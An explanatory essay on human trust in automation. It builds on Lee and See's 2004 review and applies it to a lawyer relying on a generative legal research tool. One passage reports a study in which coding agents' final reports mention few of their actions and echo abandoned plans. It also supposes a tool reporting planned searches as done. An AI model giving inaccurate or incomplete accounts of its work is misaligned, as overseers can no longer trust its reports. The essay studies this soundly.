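# When Trust Guides Reliance on Automation That Users Cannot Fully Understand

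## Trust, reliance and the claim that connects them

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers try to explain why people rely on some automated systems and refuse to use others, and why they so often rely on them too much or too little. Much of the older work deals with aircraft, ships and industrial plants, but the same questions now arise about software that writes text.

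John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, reviewed this research in *Trust in automation* (2004). They argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, and when situations come up that nobody planned for. People who can't work out what a machine will do still have to decide whether to use it, and they decide partly by how much they trust it.

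This claim describes how people behave under certain conditions. It is not advice to trust machines, and Lee and See open their paper with accidents in which doing so went badly. Where procedures cover nearly everything and the equipment is simple, people can act on what they know, and trust matters less. "Guides" is also weaker than "determines", and Lee and See state that other things affect reliance too. Their advice is for designers and trainers, who they think should help users trust a system about as much as it deserves. That advice depends on the description being right, because adjusting people's trust would have little point if it didn't affect what they did.

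### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. For example, an autopilot controls a process, and a legal search engine selects data. The definition is broad enough to include today's generative AI, which Lee and See could not have had in mind.

Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. She would not need to trust the agent if its success were certain or if she had nothing to lose.

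Reliance is the behaviour of using a tool or acting on its output, whatever one thinks of it. Lee and See mostly treat reliance as switching the automation on or off, but grant that in practice it comes in degrees. For example, a driver can follow a navigation system turn by turn, or glance at its map and choose her own route.

To connect trust and reliance, Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to behaviour. The driver, for example, has beliefs about her navigation system because it got her around a traffic jam last month and a friend speaks well of it. From these beliefs she forms an attitude, partly a feeling, that the system will get her to work on time. Because of this attitude, she intends to follow its route this morning. She may still not follow it, perhaps because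 she is already late and has no time to type in the address.

Trust is the second step of this chain and reliance is the fourth. Lee and See distinguish them because many other factors can intervene. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The operator's workload and confidence in their own skill also affect the decision. A researcher who defined trust as the act of relying could not separate the effect of trust from the effects of these other factors. The definition would also make the central claim, that trust guides reliance, true by definition.

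People in real workplaces sometimes rely on systems they don't trust. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a data analyst at a large bank who had little or no trust in the computer system that supplied most of her figures. It sometimes garbled or lost her data. She kept using it because her job depended on it, but she also kept parallel records and reworked most of the calculations by hand, so a report took her almost twice as long as it should have. Anyone who looked only at how often she used the system would have wrongly concluded that she trusted it.

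Researchers place trust at different points in the chain. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. This willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude. The paper also distinguishes it from the act of taking a risk. A supervisor who is willing to give an employee an important account is exposed to risk only after handing it over.

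They wrote about people in organisations and limit their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no one to whom he makes himself vulnerable. On a strict reading, their definition also excludes much automation. Lee and See's definition has no such restriction. They accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies those of its designers and that people readily attribute motives to machines that talk.

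The difference between these two definitions matters less than it seems, according to *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), which found that researchers on trust in AI cite them more than any others. *Trust Us* argues that what Lee and See call trust is what Mayer and his co-authors would call perceived trustworthiness. People weigh it against the risks they see in the situation, and the result is the willingness that the 1995 paper calls trust. This differs slightly from the 1995 model, in which people weigh the willingness itself against the risk and the result is an act. But it explains how a driver can sincerely say she trusts her navigation system and then stay on her usual road. She is reporting an attitude, and her intention is different. It also means that a survey that asks people whether they trust a tool and an experiment that counts how often they follow it measure different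 things. Here, trust means the attitude, as Lee and See define it.

### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See take their terms for the two kinds of inappropriate reliance, misuse and disuse, from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. In that paper, misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See add that people who misuse automation unknowingly violate an assumption on which its good performance depends.

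Their main example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About an hour into the trip, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed two abbreviations, SOL and DR, on a screen about three inches high. The autopilot wasn't programmed to detect the change and kept steering. The following night the ship ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

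*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows that the crew had many chances to notice the GPS error. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot could only agree with it. An alarm for bad position data did not sound because it compared two estimates based on the same speed and heading. The ship also had an independent radio navigation system, which investigators had no reason to think faulty, but the officers did not deliberately check the GPS against it. The second officer did not act when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water dead ahead. He had also told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The crew missed the error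 for more than 34 hours according to the NTSB, or 24 hours according to Lee and See.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause, along with poor training, faults in the system's design and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. Overreliance is a behaviour, but the evidence for the attitude behind it is weaker. The officers' testimony suggested that they thought the GPS was better than their other instruments. From this the NTSB concluded that three and a half years of reliable service "may have" persuaded them that they no longer needed a second source.

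Lee and See's example of disuse is a single sentence about paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. They draw it from Zuboff's later book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of the book in the Christian Science Monitor, describes pulp-mill operators who had spent years learning to judge the pulp at first hand and now had to watch a computer instead. This change pushed operators towards opposite errors. Some found themselves dependent on a machine they did not trust, while others came to rely on it so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed up on the screen.

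Disuse can have causes other than distrust. Zuboff's 1981 paper describes a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts. Six months later, none of the twenty analysts had used it. They complained that it encroached on the thinking part of their work, and the analyst Zuboff quotes asked why he should let a machine do his thinking for him. The analysts may also have doubted the system's accuracy, but they did not give that as their reason.

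### How well trust fits the tool

Lee and See use four terms to describe how trust can match or fail to match what a system can do.

*Calibration* is how closely a user's trust matches the system's capability. If a navigation system finds the best route nine times in ten and a driver expects about that, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects perfection, she overtrusts the system, which tends to lead to misuse. If she expects it to fail half the time, she distrusts it, which tends to lead to disuse.

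*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three tools are right 55, 75 and 95 per cent of the time, and a user's trust in them, on the same scale, is 72, 75 and 78. Her average trust matches the tools' average accuracy, but a 40-point range in accuracy has produced only a 6-point range in trust, so she trusts the worst tool too much and the best too little.

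*Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. Someone might trust a word processor's spelling checker but not its grammar advice. People seem to make such distinctions only partly. In the simulated process plant of Muir and Moray's *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process* (1996), distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component.

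*Temporal specificity* is how quickly trust follows changes in capability, whether over time or in a new situation. The Royal Majesty's officers placed trust in the GPS that had too little temporal specificity. It matched the GPS's record over several years but did not change when the antenna cable came loose.

Good scores on all four make appropriate reliance more likely but cannot guarantee it. Reliance is appropriate when users accept output that is right and reject output that is wrong. Wisniewski and colleagues object to judging whether reliance is appropriate by trust alone, since a driver can rate her navigation system accurately and still follow it off the interstate when she should have stayed on, because she underestimates her own sense of direction.

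### Generative AI and the lawyer's motion

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code on request. A large language model, the kind that produces text, learns from an enormous amount of writing which words tend to follow others, and it uses those patterns to build an answer piece by piece. Citations to court cases follow a regular pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviated series of law reports, a page and a year. A model can complete that pattern convincingly whether or not the case exists, because it does not look the case up as it writes. Makers of legal research tools therefore connect the model to a database of real decisions, which makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misstate what a real case decided. Both kinds of error read as fluently as accurate text, so readers can't detect them from the style.

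A hypothetical lawyer has handled contract disputes in her own state for fifteen years. She must now file a motion under the law of another state, which the contract specifies but she has never studied. She describes the facts to an AI research tool and gets back a competent-looking draft that cites a dozen cases, none of which she recognises. She would notice at once if a draft on her own state's law omitted the leading case, but she does not know what the leading case is in the other state. Professional rules still hold her responsible for whatever she files.

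Her trust in the tool comes mostly from work she has done with it at home, where she could see that it was usually right. Whether that trust fits the new job is a question of specificity, and she has little evidence to answer it. The situation is unfamiliar to her but not necessarily unanticipated in Lee and See's sense. The tool's designers may have planned for all fifty states and tested it on each, or tested it on only a few large ones. The draft would look much the same to her either way.

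## Why complete understanding is impractical, and when trust takes over

The lawyer with the out-of-state motion could in principle study how her research tool works, or study the other state's law, before deciding how much of the draft to use, but she can't do either before her deadline. Lee and See call a complete understanding "impractical", which is weaker than "impossible". More time or better training would remove some of the obstacles, but not all of them.

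### Sources of complexity

Many automated systems have several modes and behave differently in each. A system with only twenty on-off settings has more than a million possible configurations, so its makers can test only some of them, and a user will see even fewer. Someone who understands each part may not foresee what the parts will do together. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver and the autopilot each worked as designed, but together they took the ship off course.

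A user may also be unable to follow how a system gets from its input to its output, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, quotes Humphreys's 2009 definition that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce in practice. The same is true of more ordinary software. A driver could learn from a textbook how navigation systems choose routes, but she could not retrace every comparison behind this morning's route. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. It varies from person to person and shrinks as someone learns, though for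 some processes it never disappears.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settled which elements are relevant. If they are the main stages of a simulation, a scientist can know them all, and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful anybody needs to. Durán and Formanek avoid this problem by calling a computation opaque when people can't check its correctness by hand. They borrow the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. The proof needed a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, too many for a person to work through in a reasonable time.

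Beisbart accepts that most simulations are opaque in this way but prefers a broader definition, under which a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why it produces its results. This definition suits language models better, because even with a complete record of every multiplication inside the model, the lawyer would not know why it cited one case and not another.

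*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) lists three causes of opacity that other philosophers have proposed: a person's lack of technical skill, poor working practice, and the limits of human nature. Training might remove the first, and better practice the second. Alvarado argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning has none of these causes. If so, a more skilled user would not remove it.

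Humphreys's definition refers to what a person knows at a particular moment, and that knowledge can also go out of date. If a vendor replaced the language model behind a research tool, a lawyer who had spent months learning the tool's weaknesses would know only those of the old model, even though the screen might look the same.

A user may also have too little time to apply what she knows. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) noted that industrial control-room operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system does not have that time. She may know the plant well in general but have very little information about its present state.

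### Situations nobody planned for

Bainbridge also explained why unexpected events fall to people. A designer can automate a response only after working out what the situation will be and what to do about it. This leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. On this account, people handle unplanned situations because nothing else in the system can, whether or not they are well prepared.

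Operators who have to take over from automation are often badly prepared. Physical skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when taking over. Bainbridge argued that an operator in this position needs more skill than average, because something has probably gone wrong with the process.

Written procedures have the same limit as automation, since the people who write them must also foresee the situation. Bainbridge pointed out that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". Training cannot prepare operators for every situation either, because a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and engineers may not know how a plant will behave even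 in a fault they have predicted, if it has never happened. Trainers can only teach general strategies for such cases and let people practise solving problems.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on this point by criticising the field for treating variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control. It argues that this variation is indispensable and that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it.

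An unanticipated situation is different from an unfamiliar one. Bainbridge suggested using simulators to give operators experience of rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. The first time a trainee meets one of these events, it is unfamiliar but not unanticipated. Now suppose a judge in one rural county insists on an unusual form of motion that the designers of the research tool have never heard of. The situation is unanticipated, but it is familiar to local lawyers, who have known about the judge's requirement for years. It would still be unfamiliar to the lawyer from out of state.

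When a situation is only unfamiliar, a user might find the answer in a manual or get it from a colleague, but nobody has a ready answer to an unanticipated one. Lee and See refer to unanticipated situations, but their reasoning also applies to unfamiliar ones when the user has no time to find someone who knows the answer.

### The argument from complexity to trust

Lee and See don't set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes to roughly this:

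1. A user has to decide whether to rely on the system.
2. She can't calculate the best choice, because she doesn't know how likely the system is to succeed in this situation.
3. No procedure tells her what to do, and she can't watch the system closely enough to catch its mistakes.
4. Something else therefore has to tip her decision.
5. Her trust in the system tips it.

The idea that trust can take over when complete understanding is impractical comes from research on people. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in 1968 that trust reduces complexity because someone who trusts acts as though certain things won't go wrong, and so has fewer possibilities to consider. In a 1999 review of research on trust in organisations, which Lee and See cite, Roderick Kramer described trust as a social decision heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing how to deal with others under uncertainty. For example,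 a manager who can't observe an employee all day may hand over a task because she trusts him to do it well. Lee and See extend this to automation, arguing that trust replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical, and that it lets people act on expectations about what others can do where they would otherwise need fixed procedures.

### How well the argument holds

People can't always choose whether to rely on automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to workers, so it isn't clear that they distrusted the machine. But when a manager was present, they left the automation on, whatever they thought of it. Trust can still affect how people work with a system they have to use, as with the bank analyst in Zuboff's study who kept parallel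 records.

The user can often calculate whether to rely on automation even without understanding it completely. Suppose an automatic controller gets a batch of paper pulp right 95 per cent of the time and a spoiled batch costs $20,000. Running the batch by hand costs an extra $2,000 in labour and, for simplicity, never fails. The expected loss from relying on the controller is 5 per cent of $20,000, or $1,000, so the operator should rely on it. If the success rate falls below 90 per cent, the expected loss exceeds the $2,000 labour cost and she should switch to manual control.

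She can do this without knowing anything about how the controller works. Similarly, Beisbart argues that scientists may reasonably use instruments without knowing much about how they function. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes that people also lack access to many of their own brain processes, even though they can track what goes in and what comes out.

The operator does need to know the controller's success rate under today's conditions. If the mill has just started using a kind of wood that nobody has tried with the controller, the rate might still be 95 per cent or might have dropped to 80, and she should make opposite decisions in the two cases. The argument is therefore stronger if it depends on her not knowing this rate. She could work it out from a complete understanding of the controller or from a long record in the same conditions. In an unanticipated situation she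 has no such record, and the controller's complexity makes it hard to work out the rate from how it is built.

Partial understanding can help a user decide how much to trust automation, though it doesn't replace trust. Lee and See cite a study of pilots using a display that predicted the movement of aircraft. Knowing that the predictions were only partly reliable helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention properly between the predictions and the raw data.

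The operator could also include her best guess about the success rate in the calculation. Some researchers would call this guess her trust. Lee and See think such calculations give a useful standard for how much a person ought to trust, but probably overstate how much people really calculate. They note that even experts seldom compare all their options consciously. But if people rarely calculate when they could, trust may also guide reliance where a full evaluation is possible, which would make the boundary of Lee and See's claim less sharp than it looks.

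Some procedures do cover situations that nobody anticipated, such as the rule "if in doubt, shut down." Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Shutdown doesn't work for an aircraft in flight, because someone has to keep flying it while working out what is wrong. People therefore rely on trust most when stopping is expensive or dangerous. The lawyer, for example, can put the draft aside and research the law from the beginning, but she may then miss her deadline.

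Certification helps more with unfamiliar situations than with unanticipated ones, because certifiers can test only what they think of. If an independent body published the research tool's accuracy on each state's law, the lawyer would have something close to the number she lacks, but she would have to trust that body's testing. Lee and See, again drawing on Kramer, note that people trust engineers because of the profession's education and regulation, without knowing how able a particular engineer is. Trusting an institution instead of a tool is an improvement if the institution has better information than the user. But Lee and See warn that trust based on rules and roles can collapse in abnormal situations, where the usual assurances no longer apply.

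There is good evidence that automation is hard to supervise, at least for continuous processes. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. And when a computer decides faster than a person, using more information, its supervisor can't check in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, Bainbridge saw no good way to decide between the supervisor and the computer when they disagree. A lawyer can check a draft motion more easily, because it doesn't change while she compares it with an independent source.

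Lee and See accept that trust matters less where these conditions are absent, as in stable organisations that run on procedures. They draw a parallel with a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, in which the Americans were more trusting of other people in general. One explanation they report is that stable, committed relationships in Japan reduce uncertainty, and with it the need for trust. They also limit their claim to cases where people can't practically evaluate all the options. An operator with two settings and good records for both, for example, can compare them directly.

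### Trust, habit and lack of an alternative

The last step is the weakest, because what tips the user's decision could be habit, a default setting or the effort of doing the work another way. In a later essay, Luhmann reserved the word "trust" for cases in which a person considers the alternatives and accepts the risk of disappointment. He used "confidence" for cases in which the person never considers an alternative. The officers of the Royal Majesty may have stopped thinking of their other instruments as an alternative to the GPS, in which case they had confidence in it, in Luhmann's sense. Under Lee and See's broader definition, this attitude would be trust. Neither term would fit an officer who copied down GPS coordinates every hour only out of habit.

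Researchers disagree about how far trust explains people's reliance on automation, and the answer probably depends on the circumstances. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes trust as a long-recognised key determinant of whether people use automation. In a US Army report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) consider it unclear how closely people's reported trust matches their use of automation.

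According to Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir argued in a 2015 review that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide, and when they can't judge how much the automation is helping them. They also listed factors that can change reliance while trust stays the same, including time and effort (which Lee and See also mention), the available alternatives, and the operator's physical well-being. Patton herself hypothesizes that when a task is very difficult, people are almost forced to depend on automation to perform acceptably. The few studies she found that varied workload gave inconclusive results.

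Hoff and Bashir's condition about freedom fits Lee and See's argument, which begins with a choice about whether to rely on automation. The condition about judging how much the tool helps is harder to reconcile with that argument. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when people lack the knowledge to decide another way. Someone who can't tell whether a tool is helping lacks much of that knowledge, so her trust should matter more, but Hoff and Bashir expect it to matter less.

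Part of the conflict disappears once we separate knowing how a system works from seeing how well it performs. A driver may not know how her navigation system chooses a route, but she can see whether she got to work on time. She can base her trust on those results, and under both accounts that trust should influence whether she follows the next route.

The accounts still conflict when users cannot see the results either. Users might realise that their trust has little basis and follow something else, such as a colleague's advice or their firm's policy. Or trust might still influence their decisions in the moment, while the general trust they report in a survey, formed on other tasks, predicts those decisions poorly. In the second case, Lee and See's claim would still hold but would be hard to confirm. Researchers could test this by raising or lowering people's trust in a tool whose results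 they never see, then measuring whether their reliance changes.

Lee and See's claim is better supported when people can see whether a tool they can't explain has worked. Most of the experiments they reviewed used simplified simulations of real systems, such as a pasteurisation plant, and in at least one of them operators' trust followed changes in the plant's performance. The lawyer, however, may not learn how well her tool performed until the other side replies to her motion.

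## How trust forms from partial information

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Before she files her motion, the lawyer has some of each. She has seen how the tool handles her own state's law. It lists its sources and gives an account of its reasoning, and the vendor has published a description of its purpose.

*Performance* is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it has been. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the user's task.

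People trust each other on similar grounds. A man may trust his accountant because her figures have always been right, because she follows principles he accepts, or because he believes she wants to help him. Mayer and colleagues called these grounds ability, integrity and benevolence, and Lee and See match them to performance, process and purpose.

### What the lawyer can learn about her tool

Performance is usually the easiest of the three to observe. Suppose the lawyer has checked 200 of the tool's citations in home-state contract cases and found four wrong. This is good evidence of the tool's accuracy in those cases, but weaker evidence of its accuracy in another state, whose decisions the vendor's database may cover less well. Small lapses can also lower trust more than they should. In the simulated plant that Muir and Moray used, operators based their trust mainly on how competent the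 automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance.

The lawyer learns about the tool's process when it shows her what it searched for, which cases it found and why it cited them. Lee and See assumed that a designer would decide what such a display contained. But a language model writes much of the display itself, so the display can be wrong in the same ways as the draft.

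*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much such accounts leave out. The study compared the final reports of coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run software for a developer, with automatic logs of their actions. Across more than 5,000 real sessions, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This isn't alarming in itself, because a summary has to leave most things out. But the reports covered about as much of the work in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others, so a developer couldn't have treated a thin report as a warning. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan.

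A legal research tool may take fewer steps than a coding agent and describe them more fully. But if it also reports planned steps as completed, the lawyer could read that it searched the state's appellate decisions when that search had failed.

The lawyer's information about purpose comes mostly from the vendor, who wants to sell subscriptions. Between people, purpose includes whether the other person has a motive to lie, and she can reasonably ask the same about the vendor. But a label may be enough to create trust. Lee and See cite a study in which people thought a television set that showed only news had better content than one that showed everything. The words "legal AI" on a product may have a similar effect.

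People also fill gaps in one kind of information by inferring from another. After 196 correct citations, the lawyer may infer process from performance and conclude that the tool looks up every case. She may also infer performance from purpose, expecting the tool to work well in all fifty states because she read that the vendor built it for litigators in all of them. Both inferences could be wrong, since a model may get famous cases right from its training alone and still invent a case where the law is obscure.

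Trust with only one basis can be fragile. Suppose the lawyer knows only the tool's past results, and the tool misdescribes a case. She can't tell whether the other cases in the draft are real, so she may stop trusting the tool altogether. If she also knows that the tool copies case names from a database but writes its own summaries, she can distrust the summaries and still believe that the cases exist. Lee and See report that, between people, trust based on an understanding of the other's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour.

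Robust trust isn't always better, though. If the vendor switches to a worse model, the lawyer's trust should fall, but her faith in the vendor's good intentions may prevent that.

### Analysis, analogy and feeling

Lee and See describe three ways people turn this information into trust. When people judge *analytically*, they weigh evidence, as the mill operator would if she compared the expected costs of manual and automatic control. When they judge by *analogy*, they put the tool in a category and trust it as much as they trust other things in that category. They may choose the category based on the tool's role, reputation or manners. For example, software that writes like a courteous expert can lead people to expect an expert's performance. In the *affective* process, people respond emotionally, feeling uneasy when something doesn't fit their expectations and comfortable when it does.

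Reputation can influence people even when it is wrong. People tend to respond more slowly to a warning system that has given false alarms. In one experiment, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

Feelings can also guide people's choices before they can explain why they made them. Antoine Bechara and his colleagues studied this with a gambling task, measuring tiny changes in how well players' skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotion. Before they consciously recognised the risk, healthy players began to show this response ahead of risky choices and to avoid those choices. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason, but they showed no such response to large losses and did much worse at the task.

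When users understand little about a tool, they have little to analyze, so their trust is likely to depend mostly on analogy and feeling. The lawyer can't estimate the tool's error rate in the other state, but she can see that it is a legal research tool from a well-known publisher, and she will have some feeling about the draft as she reads it. Lee and See also think that feelings affect analysis more than the reverse. A lawyer who is relieved to have a draft may check it less carefully for faults.

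Feelings can still be useful. The gamblers' feelings helped them because those feelings came from wins and losses in the same game. The lawyer's sense that a draft looks right comes from practice in her own state. It may help her notice a badly organised argument anywhere, but not a missing precedent from the other state.

### Whether trust begins with faith

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, proposed that trust develops as people first learn to predict what a partner will do, then come to see the partner as a dependable person, and finally have faith that the partner will go on caring in situations they have never faced together. Their survey of established couples supported the distinction between predictability, dependability and faith, but it is weaker evidence for the order because these couples' trust had already developed.

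Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the order proposed for couples, from predictability to dependability to faith. She and Moray tested this in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where operators could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The operators rated how far they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), how far they could count on it to do its job (dependability), and how well it would cope with other states of the system in future (faith). The rating that best predicted their overall trust in the pump was faith early on, then dependability, and finally predictability, which is the reverse of the order Muir expected.

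Lee and See explain that people often know what a machine is for before they have seen it work. Muir and Moray's operators had a written description of the automation's purpose, so they could have faith in it before they had any record to judge it by. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available and does not develop in fixed stages. They cite Zuboff's field study, in which workers' trust developed in the opposite order, from trial and error to an understanding of the technology and then to a leap of faith.

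Later experiments did not reproduce Muir and Moray's result. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulated plant and followed the original procedure with twelve students in Japan. The analysis excluded three who crashed the system. Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points tested. Just after the students first used the automatic pump, their dependability ratings accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in overall trust, and faith ratings for 45 per cent. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran two more experiments, one of them with engineering students like those in the original study. In both, dependability was again the best predictor at the start, and predictability and faith became important later.

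One possible reason for the difference is that people have become used to automation. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), the published account of the Japanese experiment, notes that its operators used automatic control more than manual control, unlike those in Muir and Moray's study. According to the thesis, the students left the pump on automatic about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original experiment.

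The new result has its own weaknesses. The sample of nine people is very small, and the question about dependability, whether you can count on the pump to do its job, nearly restates the question about overall trust, so it isn't surprising that the answers agreed. However, both questions came from Muir and Moray's questionnaire, and faith still came first in their study. The Japanese students also started with a detailed manual, so a written description doesn't seem to be enough to make people begin with faith.

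Treating "faith first" as a rule would therefore be unwise. But none of these experiments found that trust began with predictability, so there is little support for the idea that people come to trust a machine the way they come to trust a partner. Lee and See's view that the order depends on the available information is plausible. Researchers could test it properly by giving one group only a description of a tool and another group only its record, and comparing how their trust develops.

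### Length, fluency and confident wording

A tool's appearance can easily sway someone who judges it by category and feeling. Lee and See describe several examples from before language models. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on things like a fast response, a street address and photographs of the organisation. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of the author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

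With language models, the text itself can have this effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from three models were right. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, with a model's answer and explanation for each. Most didn't know enough to answer the exam questions alone, so they were in roughly the lawyer's position.

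In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how often people gave a higher estimate to a right answer than to a wrong one when one of each was picked at random. Guessing would do this half the time, and the participants did it about 60 per cent of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. So these probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and little of it reached the reader. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had poor resolution.

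People also overestimated how often the models got the exam questions right. This finding is harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 55 per cent of these questions right, so anyone who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The models are also old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But neither point explains why people were so bad at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

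In the second experiment, with 179 other participants, the researchers varied the explanations by instructing the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to explain the answer at length, briefly or not at all. They spread the nine resulting styles evenly across the questions, so the style of an explanation did not indicate whether the answer was right.

The participants nevertheless gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with no explanation, a difference small enough to be chance.

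"I am sure" is reasonable evidence when a speaker chooses those words honestly, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging a model's answers when the wording matched its internal confidence. Trusting an explanation because it is long is harder to justify. Readers may see length as a sign of knowledge because people who know little about a subject usually can't write much about it, but a language model can write at length about anything.

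The participants may have been reasonable to go along with the models. Those who saw exam questions also had to answer them, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Someone who knows less than the tool can do worse by distrusting it, even if she rightly suspects that it makes mistakes.

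In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw on a wider range of research to argue that people confuse a polished style with reliability. They point out that language models can imitate experts by adding citations, organising their answers and writing in an assertive tone. This is a particular problem for the lawyer, who can't treat these features as warning signs because a good motion should have them too.

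### The objection that machines have no motives

Purpose is the hardest of the three bases to apply to a machine. Between people, purpose involves loyalty, goodwill and shared values, which Lee and See consider the most fundamental elements of trust. A machine has none of these. If a friend promises to wake you for a flight and doesn't bother, you may feel betrayed, but if your alarm clock fails, you are only annoyed. One could therefore argue that people can rely on machines but can't trust them, and that "trust in automation" is a misleading name for expecting a machine to work.

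The objection that people cannot trust a machine because it does not care about them is partly a dispute about the word "trust." Lee and See define trust as an attitude of the user, which does not require the agent to care. A person can have that attitude toward a machine, and it seems to behave much like trust in people. In one experiment they describe, participants ran a simulated plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to someone they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases, and participants' trust dropped quickly in both when the pump performed badly. Consistent with the objection, though, how participants thought others saw them affected whether they handed the pump to the supposed operator, but not whether they handed it to the machine.

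Lee and See's more substantial reply is that automation embodies its designers' intentions. This works well for an ordinary autopilot. Engineers wrote the rules that keep the aircraft on its heading, so someone who knows what the engineers intended has good reason to expect the autopilot to do it. If it fails because the engineers were careless, that person can even feel let down by them.

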